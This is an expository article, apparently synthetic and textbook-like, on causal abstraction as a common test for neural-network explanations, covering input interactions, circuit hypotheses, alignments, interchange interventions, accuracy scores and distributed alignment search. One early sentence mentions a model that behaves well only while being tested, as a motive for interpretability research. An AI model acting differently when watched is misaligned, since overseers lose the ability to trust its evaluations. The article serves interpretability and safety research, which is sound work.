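# Causal abstraction as a common standard for judging neural network explanations

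## Two kinds of explanation and why they need a shared test

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal model is a correct simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of why neural networks produce the outputs they do, use it to check their explanations. Some of these explanations refer only to the network's input, while others describe components inside the network. For example, suppose a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". An explanation based on the input might be that the words "Mary" and "gave" together raise the prediction's score by an amount that neither adds alone. An explanation based on components might be that an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another, copies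 "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the output.

The two explanations could be true at once, but they could also both be false. Researchers usually test them with experiments that have little in common.

### Input interactions and circuits

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explains a network's outputs in terms of its input. The group divides an input into a handful of variables (ten words or phrases, for a language model) and makes a copy for every possible combination of variables replaced with a neutral baseline value. These copies are called masked states, and ten variables give 1,024 of them. The researchers run the network on all of them and fit a sum of weighted AND and OR terms that reproduces the outputs. This sum is an input-interaction explanation. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren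 and Lou, 2026) reports that a fairly small number of terms is enough for networks that classify images, continue texts or recognise three-dimensional shapes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the method to study how a language model's answers shift with the wording of a prompt, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model on example answers.

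Explanations in terms of internal parts come from a larger and more scattered community, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field's modern form to the "Circuits" programme of Chris Olah and his co-authors, who in 2020 described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Later researchers extended the idea from image networks to language models. Tests of outward behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it, and many of these researchers, motivated by safety, hope that examining the mechanism would catch what such tests miss. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods can do this.

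*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a circuit as part of a graph. The graph shows the network's components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows, and a circuit is a subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that certain named components and connections carry out that behaviour. In a well-known example, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a group of interacting attention heads that GPT-2 Small, a small language model, uses to pick out the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

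The assumptions behind the two programmes look opposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that circuit research assumes that a simpler algorithm than the full network can explain the behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network runs this algorithm. Zhang and colleagues explicitly contrast their work with studies of individual neurons and circuits. They hold that interactions are "encoded by the entire ANN" (artificial neural network) rather than by particular neurons. They add that interactions transfer across inputs and models in a way that neurons do not, and may therefore be more fundamental.

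In a network that recognises eyeglasses in photographs of faces, the 100 most frequent interactions covered on average 83.0% of the strong interactions in an image, which is good evidence that these are not flukes of single photographs. But every figure of this sort comes from the network's outputs on masked inputs, so it is weak evidence about where in the network anything happens. The transfer experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe also test only interactions, not neurons. An interaction between "Mary" and "gave" could be a fact about the output of the whole network and still arise in a single attention head. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the related point that the usual opposition between inner mechanism and outward behaviour is misleading, because studies of behaviour help to establish what a mechanism has to explain. On this reading the two programmes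 need not be rivals, but finding out whether they are requires a common test.

### A network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are the inputs, the numbers at each internal unit and the outputs, and its rules are the arithmetic fixed by training. An activation is the value that an internal unit (or a group of units) takes when the network runs on a given input. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its rule compute it, and everything downstream then runs as usual.

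Two networks small enough to check by hand show why interventions are useful. Let X₁ and X₂ represent two words, each with the value 1 when the word is present and 0 when a mask replaces it. The first network has one internal unit, H = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1), and its output Y equals H, so Y is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The second network has two internal units, A = max(0, X₁ − X₂) and B = max(0, X₂ − X₁), and its output is Y = (X₁ + X₂ − A − B)/2. Both networks give the same output for all four inputs.

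The interaction explanation "X₁ AND X₂, with weight 1" fits both networks perfectly. The claim "one internal unit detects that both words are there" is true of the network with H but false of the one with A and B. Masking cannot show this difference, because the two networks give the same output for every masked state, but intervening on activations can. With both words in place, setting H to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, while setting A or B to 0 in the other network leaves the output unchanged.

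For years, researchers looked for information in a network's activations with probes, small classifiers trained to read off some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun. Probes can't replace interventions, because a network may hold information it never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an intervention can establish that a component matters for some behaviour without establishing what the component computes. If the output vanishes when we set H to 0, we know that H is needed, but we would need further interventions with predictions attached to show that H stands for "both words are there".

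*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can read its weights and arithmetic. But we lack a description that a person can follow. An explanation is best thought of as a second causal model with far fewer variables, which we judge by whether it faithfully simplifies the network. People who study the weather or an economy face much the same problem, because they too want to reason about a few large quantities in a system of many small interacting ones. Interpretability researchers have one great advantage over them, since they can measure and set every small quantity exactly.

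Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network really computes, so an explanation can be partly faithful. An account of the Mary sentence might give the right answer for nine interventions in ten. It would be odd to call that account simply false, or to call it true without mentioning the tenth case.

### Why the usual scores do not compare

Zhang and colleagues score an explanation by how well it fits the network's outputs on masked inputs. They keep the 100 strongest interactions and compute the coefficient of determination, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always guessing the average output. R² is about 0.997 across their models. Circuit researchers more often switch off everything outside the circuit, by replacing activations with zero, an average or values from another input, and measure how much of the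 network's performance on the task remains.

If a circuit for the Mary sentence keeps 85% of performance, we can't say whether it is a better or worse explanation than one with an R² of 0.997, because the two numbers measure different things. R² here compares a formula with the intact network over masked copies of particular inputs. The 85% compares a damaged network with an undamaged one, usually over a collection of prompts for a single task, and doesn't require a separate formula. As the two small networks show, a high R² is compatible with any internal workings that give the right outputs. A high percentage for the circuit shows that the remaining parts suffice for the task, but doesn't explain step by step what they do.

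The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of score. In the network with A and B, one could propose a circuit that leaves out both units, so that X₁ and X₂ feed directly into Y. Switching A and B off changes the output to (X₁ + X₂)/2. On prompts that contain both words, this is 1, the same as in the intact network, so a circuit test that used only such prompts would give the hypothesis a perfect score. When only one word is present, the output is 1/2, whereas in the intact network A and B lower it to 0.

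Both communities call what they measure "faithfulness", but the word has several definitions. Zhang and colleagues use it for a close fit combined with a short list of terms. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, divides it into two quantities: how much task performance a circuit keeps, and how closely its behaviour matches the full model's. A circuit that does the task better than the full model scores well on the first and badly on the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate variables inside language models, defines faithfulness as the share of examples on which an interchange intervention changes the output as expected. An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Ranking explanations by their published faithfulness figures would therefore compare different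 quantities.

### Causal abstraction as the common language

Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as the common language for this field in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They worry that researchers may tell "just-so" stories, neat accounts with no connection to what happens inside the model, and that without shared terms nobody can say precisely how such a story differs from a finding. They show that many existing techniques, including circuit analysis, are special cases of one scheme.

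The scheme also covers methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs. The closest example to Zhang's interactions is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Geiger and colleagues observe that running a network on a chosen input is an intervention that sets the input variables, so LIME's measure of fit compares two causal models under interventions on inputs alone. They also warn that such a method gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, even if their internal structures differ, and so by itself reveals nothing about the steps between input and output. Zhang's interactions are not among their examples, but the same reasoning applies, because masking a word intervenes on an input and switching off an attention head intervenes on an internal variable of the same causal model.

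Both programmes can therefore be judged by whether the explanation still agrees with the network after matching interventions on each. For an interaction explanation the interventions are maskings of the input, and for a circuit hypothesis that assigns roles to its parts they include changes to activations. An interaction explanation makes no prediction about what happens when someone sets an internal unit to zero. It would be unfair to penalise it for that, but its perfect fit on masked inputs should not count in its favour when the test is an intervention on internal units.

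The answer also has to be a matter of degree. The framework deliberately lets researchers choose how to measure the similarity of the two models' states, which interventions to sample and how often, and how to summarise the results as a number (by averaging, for instance). If two groups make the same choices, their numbers mean the same thing.

The score also has to come with its domain, the range of inputs and interventions for which it holds. The circuit without A and B scores perfectly on prompts with both words and fails on prompts with one, so its score is nearly useless without the domain. Geiger and colleagues note that, for safety reasons, an explanation could need to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, while faithfulness matters less on others. An average over all inputs could hide a failure on the inputs that require perfect faithfulness.

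Not everyone agrees that the field now has a common language. Hu and colleagues cite the work of Geiger and colleagues as one of several "localized practices" and argue that the field still lacks a general logic for moving from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standardised evaluation and propose their own framework. These doubts have some merit because causal abstraction is flexible. Two groups could both adopt it, choose different interventions and measures of similarity, and get numbers as hard to compare as the ones they have now. Causal abstraction does at least require them to state those choices, so readers can see where they differ.

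## How to state an explanation as a causal model of the network

An explanation such as "this attention head copies 'Mary' to the output" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which other names the head copies, what happens in a sentence without a second name, or which activations of the head count as "Mary". If an experiment contradicts the author's expectations, the author can still answer these questions in a way that fits the result. Causal abstraction prevents this by requiring a second causal model and a mapping from that model onto the network, stated precisely enough that a single intervention can contradict the explanation.

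Geiger and colleagues show how to state an explanation as a causal model using a small task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one pair matches. For example, pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square gives False, while pentagon, square, triangle, square gives True.

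Suppose someone thinks a network solves this task by checking each pair and then comparing the two results. Turning this explanation into a causal model takes four steps.

1. Choose the high-level variables and their values. Here there are four inputs, X₁ to X₄, with three possible shapes each, two intermediate variables, Y₁ and Y₂, which are True or False, and an output Z, also True or False.
2. Write a rule for each variable that is not an input. Y₁ is True when X₁ = X₂, Y₂ is True when X₃ = X₄, and Z is True when Y₁ = Y₂.
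3. Assign parts of the network to each variable, and say which activations of those parts correspond to which value.
4. List the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the model.

By choosing the variables in step 1, the author already makes a claim about how the network works. A model with one intermediate variable, the number of matching pairs, would give the same answers (True unless the number is 1), but it would not imply that the network checks the pairs separately.

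The rules in step 2 also have to cover combinations that no input produces. For example, if the input is again pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, but Y₁ is set to False by hand, the rule for Z compares False with False, so the answer changes from False to True. The author has therefore predicted what the network will do when the first two shapes match but its internal result for that comparison is False. The network never gets into that state by itself, so its inputs and outputs alone can't show whether the prediction is right.

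### The alignment and the exact condition

Steps 3 and 4 make up the alignment. The alignment sorts the network's variables into groups that do not overlap, with one group for each high-level variable and one, possibly empty, for the remaining variables. For each high-level variable, it also translates the group's activations into the variable's values. The translation may be undefined for some activations, but every high-level value needs at least one activation pattern that translates to it.

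The alignment fully determines two maps. The map τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network, meaning a value for every input, internal unit and output, into a complete state of the high-level model. It translates each group separately and ignores the leftover units. The map ω (omega) translates interventions in the same way. If an intervention sets all the units in Y₁'s group to a pattern that translates to False, ω turns it into "set Y₁ to False".

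Many interventions on the network have no high-level counterpart, and ω is undefined for them. In an election example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), the low-level model contains 99 voters and two advertisements that may sway them, and the high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. But forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters. Setting one unit out of a group of four in a neural network raises the same difficulty.

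The exact condition compares two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the high-level model. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state with τ. Or one can translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the high-level model, and let that run. Write N for the network, M for the high-level model, a subscript for the intervention, and Solve for the complete state that a model settles into. The condition is then

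τ(Solve(Nᵢ)) = Solve(M_ω(i)) for every intervention i on which ω is defined.

If this condition holds, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment. The model and the network must agree on every high-level variable, including the intermediate ones, so a single disagreement breaks the condition. The next section covers scores for explanations that nearly meet it. The leftover units keep running by their own rules throughout. Putting a unit in that group means only that the explanation doesn't specify its value.

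The translation is usually obvious for inputs and outputs, but someone has to construct it for internal units. Geiger and colleagues run the network and the high-level model on the same input and pair each group's activations with the value of its variable. If the same activation pattern is paired with both True and False, no translation exists and the explanation fails before anyone intervenes. The translation is undefined for patterns that no input produces.

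### A network built to fit its explanation

Geiger and colleagues also wrote out the weights of a network that carries out the two-check algorithm. The network receives each shape as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. If the first pair of shapes is a and b, four units in the first hidden layer compute a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂, and replace any negative result with 0 (ReLU). All four units are 0 when the shapes match. For a pentagon and a square, they are 0.824, 0, 0 and 0.757. Their sum, 1.581, is the distance p between the two shapes. Four more units do the same for the second pair, whose distance is q.

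The second hidden layer combines the distances, and one of the two output units ends up with the value

max(0, |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)),

where ε is a small positive number. The other output unit is always 0. With ε = 0.1, the first output is a tenth of the remaining distance when exactly one pair matches, and 0 in every other case. (The paper labels this unit "True", but by its own formula the unit is positive only when the right answer is False, so the labels have to change places and a tie has to count as True.) The alignment is as follows.

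| High-level variable | Network units | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ to X₄ | two input units each | the two numbers for a shape become that shape; anything else is undefined |
| Y₁ | the four first-layer units for the first pair | all zero becomes True; the six patterns from unequal shapes become False |
| Y₂ | the four first-layer units for the second pair | the same |
| Z | the two output units | a tie becomes True; a larger first output becomes False |
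| none | the eight units of the second hidden layer | none |

When the network runs on pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the distances are p = 0 and q = 1.617, so the first output is about 0.16 and the answer is False. When it runs on square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the activations of Y₂'s four units are all zero. If those activations are copied into the first run, both distances are 0, the outputs tie, and the answer becomes True. In the high-level model, the same step sets Y₂ to True while Y₁ stays True, so Z also becomes True.

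With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to copy Y₁'s activations from one input into a run on another, the same number for Y₂, and 531,441 ways to replace both at once, each from its own source input. Geiger and colleagues supply code that confirms the exact condition holds in every case.

Aligning Y₁ with only the units for a₁ − b₁ and a₂ − b₂ would fail. A pentagon followed by a triangle makes both differences negative, so both units are 0, just as they are for two matching shapes. The pattern (0, 0) would then have to represent both True and False. The claim that the network checks the first pair in these two units is therefore wrong, although it is correct for the four units.

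Geiger and colleagues verified the exact match only for activations that real inputs produce, and it doesn't carry over to arbitrary settings of the units. For example, let the second pair be a pentagon and a triangle, which are 1.304 apart, and set Y₁'s units by hand so that they add up to only 0.01. If every pattern other than all zeros meant "no match", the high-level model would have two unequal pairs and output True. The network's first output is about 0.11, so its answer is False. This doesn't contradict the alignment, which leaves that pattern undefined because no pair of shapes produces a distance of 0.01.

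### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables (marginalisation), merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In the equality network, the alignment drops the second hidden layer, merges each group of four first-layer units into a single variable, and merges seven activation patterns into two truth values.

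Their other example is a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂. It has three hidden units with ReLU:

- Y₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂)
- Y₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)
- Y₃ = max(0, X₁ + X₂)

The output is Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)/2. Two of the Y units appeared as A and B in the previous section's small network, which subtracted them and so produced the smaller number instead.

Dropping Y₃ moves its computation into Z, which now depends directly on the inputs: Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂)/2. Merging Y₁ and Y₂ gives a single variable Y*, whose value is a pair of numbers. These steps lose very little detail, and the result is not yet an explanation. The last operation makes it readable by setting Y* to 1 when X₁ is at least as large as X₂ and 0 otherwise, and setting Z to X₁ when Y* is 1 and X₂ when it is 0. (The paper gives the test for Y* = 1 as Y₁ ≥ 0, which is always true of a ReLU unit.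 The correct test is Y₂ = 0.) On this account, the network determines which input is larger and outputs it.

Geiger and colleagues offer this model as a constructive abstraction of the network, and it gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. But it fails when someone intervenes on Y*. Suppose we run the network on (7, 2), where Y₁ is 5 and Y₂ is 0, and copy these two values into a run on (1, 2). The output is (5 + 0 + 1 + 2)/2 = 4. In the simple model, the same intervention sets Y* to 1, so the output is X₁, which is 1. The network adds half the gap between its inputs to half their sum rather than choosing one of them, so its output depends on the size of the gap, which the last merge discarded.

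It is better to merge Y₁ and Y₂ into their sum, Y* = Y₁ + Y₂, which is the gap between the numbers, and let Z = (X₁ + X₂ + Y*)/2. This model also gives 4 for the intervention above, and it matches the network for every other setting of Y₁ and Y₂. It is less like how a person would describe finding a maximum, but it describes what this network does. One could instead keep the simple model by letting ω cover only interventions on the inputs, but the test would then check nothing inside the network.

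Merging two values into one is safe if they have the same effect on everything downstream. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" loses nothing that affects the pecking. It also improves the explanation, because "it pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target.

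### Where the theory came from

The theory of causal abstraction began with an example of two quantities wrongly combined into one variable. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes how medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount while one does harm and the other does good, so no rule that predicts heart disease from the total alone can be right about both.

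To fix this, they defined an exact transformation, which extends the two-route condition to probabilistic models. After each permitted intervention, the translated distribution of low-level outcomes must equal the high-level model's distribution under the corresponding intervention. They also placed two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that reasoning about a change in temperature, for example, is reasoning about something that could happen to the molecules. And if one low-level intervention includes all the settings of another, its translation must include all the settings of the other's translation.

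Beckers and Halpern found the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues far too permissive. It lets the modeller choose ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice of ω, or of the probability distribution over background conditions, can hide real differences between two models. Beckers and Halpern first required the match to hold for every distribution, then made τ determine ω, and then considered all potential interventions instead of a list of permitted ones. Constructive abstraction, in which τ sorts low-level variables into groups, is the special case they expected to be most useful in practice.

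For neural networks, the separate choice of ω is the more worrying gap. Someone who picked ω after seeing the results could pair each intervention on the network with whichever high-level intervention happens to give the same output. Letting the alignment fix ω prevents this.

### Features spread over many neurons

Constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern defined it, has a drawback for interpretability: each low-level variable can belong to only one group. In real networks, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons, so sorting the neurons into such groups can't separate the concepts.

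A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows the difficulty. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only when both are 1. Two hidden units store the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

- Y₁ = 0.940X₁ + 0.342X₂
- Y₂ = −0.342X₁ + 0.940X₂

The output rule rotates these values back, adds them, and gives 1 if the sum is 2. Suppose we guess that Y₁ stores X₁. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) and copying in the value of Y₁ from a run on (1, 0). If the guess were right, the network would behave as if both inputs were 1 and output 1. But the sum is about 1.77, so the output is 0. The guess fails because each unit holds a mixture of both inputs, so copying one unit moves part of each.

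The solution is to change coordinates before matching anything to variables. Geiger and colleagues call an invertible change of coordinates a bijective translation. It loses no information, and the model in the new coordinates is an exact transformation of the original. Here, rotating back by 20 degrees gives two new variables equal to X₁ and X₂. Copying the first from the run on (1, 0) and then rotating forward again sets the units to 1.282 and 0.598, and the output is 1, as it should be.

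This intervention changes both units at once, by amounts that depend on the values they would otherwise have had. Earlier versions of the theory did not allow it, because their interventions replaced a variable's rule outright. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that compute a new rule from the old one, provided that they share two properties with ordinary interventions. The order of interventions on different features must not matter, and a later intervention on the same feature must override an earlier one. Fixing the tens digit of a number meets both conditions, but flipping a value between 0 and 1 does not, because a second flip restores the original value.

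An alignment map is a change of coordinates that researchers learn from the network rather than write down in advance. Geiger and colleagues needed one when they trained a network on the equality task instead of setting its weights by hand. They could not tell from the trained weights whether the network carried out the two checks, but in earlier work some of the same researchers had learned a rotation of a hidden layer under which the two-check algorithm was a constructive abstraction. A learned map is part of the explanation, so anyone who wants to check the explanation needs the map as well as the high-level model. The next section covers how to search for such a map.

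Rotations are enough if networks store concepts as directions in activation space, as many researchers suppose. Geiger and colleagues also allow non-linear maps so that the theory doesn't depend on this assumption. They point to "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which no rotation would separate.

The definitions of causal abstraction are still changing. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that there is no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related notions suits which situation. They formalize abstraction for distributed features and propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction. This form requires the two models to agree under interventions and also requires every rule of the high-level model to match its own arrangement of low-level rules. They leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction would meet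 this stricter standard.

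## How to test an explanation with interchange interventions

An alignment implies a prediction for every intervention it can translate. Researchers mostly check these predictions with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value in one run of the network with the corresponding value from another run. The alignment can normally translate the replacement value because it comes from a real input.

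A test of one high-level variable goes like this:

1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source input and record the activations of the units that the alignment assigns to the variable.
3. Run the network on the base input, but write the recorded activations into those units. Everything downstream runs as usual.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Find the variable's value on the source input, then run the model on the base input with the variable set to that value.
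5. Compare the two outputs and note whether they agree.
6. Repeat with new inputs.

The high-level model is small and fully known, so step 4 gives a prediction before anyone touches the network.

Many papers call this swap "activation patching", but some also use that name for setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden activations and "interchange intervention" for the swap. They also distinguish the swap from activation steering, in which researchers push a model's output in some direction, for instance by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Steering can work on a component whose activation is the same for every input, while an interchange intervention on that component would replace the activation with an identical one and change nothing. Steering may therefore show researchers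 how to control a network without showing how it computes its output.

### Swaps with one source or several

The hand-built equality network from the previous section is small enough to test completely. It has 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 single-source swaps for Y₁ (whether the first pair matches), the same number for Y₂ (whether the second pair matches), and 81³ = 531,441 double-source swaps, which replace both variables at once.

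For example, suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which the answer is False. We copy Y₁'s units from a run that begins with a pentagon and a square, and Y₂'s units from a run that ends with a pentagon and a triangle. Both variables in the high-level model are now False, so the answer should become True. In the network, the distances within the two pairs are now 1.581 and 1.304. The output formula gives 0 for these distances, so the network also answers True. Swapping both variables at once can expose errors that single swaps miss, as the comparison with causal scrubbing will show.

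Many single-source tests are easy to pass because the swap shouldn't change the answer. The first pair matches in a third of inputs, so base and source have the same value of Y₁ in 3,645 of the 6,561 swaps. Suppose someone wrongly assigned Y₁ to units with no influence on the output. Swapping them would never change the answer, so the explanation would still pass 56% of the tests. A score therefore means little unless we compare it with what a useless alignment would get on the same swaps.

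### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In the notation of the previous section, with N for the network and M for the high-level model,

IIA = the probability that output(τ(Solve(Nᵢ))) = output(Solve(M_ω(i))),

where i is an interchange intervention drawn at random from a stated distribution. The hand-built network has an IIA of 1. IIA is less strict than the exact condition in one respect, since it compares only outputs, while the exact condition also covers the intermediate variables.

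If the base and every source are the same input, the swap changes nothing in either model because it writes back the activations that were already there. IIA then measures only how often the two models give the same output. If the high-level model is always correct and the network is correct 85% of the time, these swaps give an IIA of 0.85. This makes it hard for an error-free high-level model to score much above the network's accuracy, even if it describes the network's mechanism well.

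For most tasks nobody can run every swap, so the published IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, complains that researchers often report such estimates as single numbers without any margin of error. A standard inequality gives the number of swaps needed for a margin ε with error probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 95% confidence, 738 randomly drawn swaps are enough to estimate the IIA to within 5 percentage points, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point. These margins hold only if the researcher chooses the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who stops when the score looks good needs a wider margin, which is about 2.5 points for 18,445 swaps under Asiaee's simplest method for this situation. In his experiments, a method that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to reach a conclusion.

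### A general score for approximate abstraction

IIA counts every disagreement as a complete failure, which makes sense for an answer like True or False. If the output is a number, a near miss should probably count for something. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a more general score:

score = S[ Sim( τ(Solve(Nᵢ)), Solve(M_ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P.

Sim measures the similarity between two complete states of the high-level model, P is a distribution over the interventions that ω can translate, and S is a statistic that summarises the results in one number. If the score is above a cutoff η (eta), the high-level model is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. If the score measures error, it has to be below the cutoff instead. IIA is the case in which Sim is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, P covers interchange interventions, and S is the mean. Sim could also be the difference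 between the probabilities that the two models give to an answer.

The distribution P is easy to overlook, but it affects how severely a test changes the network's internal state. Suppose each high-level variable takes its value from the source with probability p and otherwise keeps its base value. Asiaee points out that p = 0.1 tests mild changes, while p = 0.5 tests much more severe ones.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the general score with addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model adds only multiples of 10, and τ translates between them by rounding every number down to the nearest ten. (The paper writes this rounding as "%10", which normally means the remainder after division by 10, but the high-level variables take only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on.) P sets the two inputs at random, Sim is the absolute difference between the two sums, and S is the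 mean.

For 12 + 25, the low-level model gives 37, which τ rounds down to 30. The high-level model receives 10 and 20 and also gives 30, so the error is 0. For 17 + 25, the low-level model gives 42, which τ rounds down to 40, but the high-level model still adds 10 and 20 and gives 30, so the error is 10. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to at least 10, so the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

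No single addition is ever off by 4.5. The largest error is 10, which would be the score if S were the maximum. The choice of S therefore affects what we can conclude from a score. If we counted exact matches, as IIA does, the high-level model would be right 55% of the time. The result also depends on P. If all the inputs ended in a digit from 0 to 4, the last digits could never add up to 10 or more, so the error would always be 0. If they all ended in a digit from 5 to 9, the error would always be 10.

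### Learning the alignment

Unlike the hand-built network, a trained network doesn't come with an alignment, so researchers used to try one group of neurons after another and keep the group with the highest IIA. This search is slow, and it can't separate concepts that share neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a rotation of a layer's activations, which is a simple kind of alignment map. After the rotation, a few of the new coordinates should hold the high-level variable. The swap then takes place in the new coordinates:

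h_new = R⁻¹( base coordinates of R·h_base + source coordinates of R·h_source ).

h_base and h_source are the layer's activations in the base and source runs, and R is the rotation. The chosen coordinates take their values from the source run, the others keep their base-run values, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back so that the network can continue.

In the two-unit network with coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, the rotation is a single angle. Suppose our guess for the direction that stores X₁ is off by an angle α. If we copy that direction's value from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), the sum that the network uses for its decision becomes 1 + cos 2α, while the explanation predicts 2. The original units are off by 20 degrees and give 1.77, a guess off by 10 degrees gives 1.94, and the correct direction gives 2. Each small correction to the angle brings the sum closer to the prediction, so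 we can find the direction without trying every angle. DAS does the same for large layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in R to reduce a measure of error.

IIA itself can't serve as that measure, because it only counts hits and misses and a tiny change in R usually leaves the count unchanged. DAS instead minimises

the sum over all training swaps of −ln(probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer).

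This is the cross-entropy loss. If the high-level model predicts True after a swap and the network gives True a probability of 0.9, the swap adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the probability is 0.1, it adds about 2.30. Training changes only R and leaves the network and the high-level model frozen, so DAS searches for structure in the network without training the network to do the task.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the equality task, with random vectors as objects, and tested three high-level models on it. One checks both pairs, one checks only the first pair, and one only remembers the first object. All three give the correct answer for every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the model that checks both pairs, while the best group of neurons from the older search reached 0.60. IIA for the model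 that only remembers the first object stayed between 0.49 and 0.52. By the third layer, IIA for the model that checks both pairs had dropped to around 0.5, probably because the network had already combined the two results.

Their second test used the language model BERT, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negating the sentences reverses the direction of the implication. DAS found a perfect match for a high-level model with two variables, one for the negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split the second variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT had apparently stored the words themselves rather than the relation between them. The same attempt to recover the first object in the equality network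 failed, with an IIA of about 0.5, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

### Why held-out pairs are needed

These scores come from the same pairs of inputs that DAS used to learn the rotation. A flexible search can fit its training pairs by accident, so the scores could be too high. The poor result for remembering the first object is some evidence against this, because the search was about as flexible there and still found nothing.

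Networks with random weights provide a more direct check, because they have never learned the task. In small random networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not raise the IIA above chance. When they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose, because the search covered far more random structure. Random structure might also raise the IIA in language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide.

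The remedy is to learn the rotation on one set of pairs and measure IIA on another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, reports IIA only on new intervention data. An even better test changes something that should not matter to the explanation, such as the wording of the instruction. A later section covers other ways a learned alignment can mislead.

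### Scaling the search to language models

Plain DAS leaves the researcher to decide how many coordinates a variable gets. For a layer with 1,024 units, a complete search would require 1,024 separate training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation. At first, each coordinate can take a mixture of its base and source values. Training gradually reduces the mixing until every coordinate comes entirely from one or the other.

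They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to output "Yes" if the amount lies within the range and "No" otherwise. It is right 85% of the time. They tested four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly.

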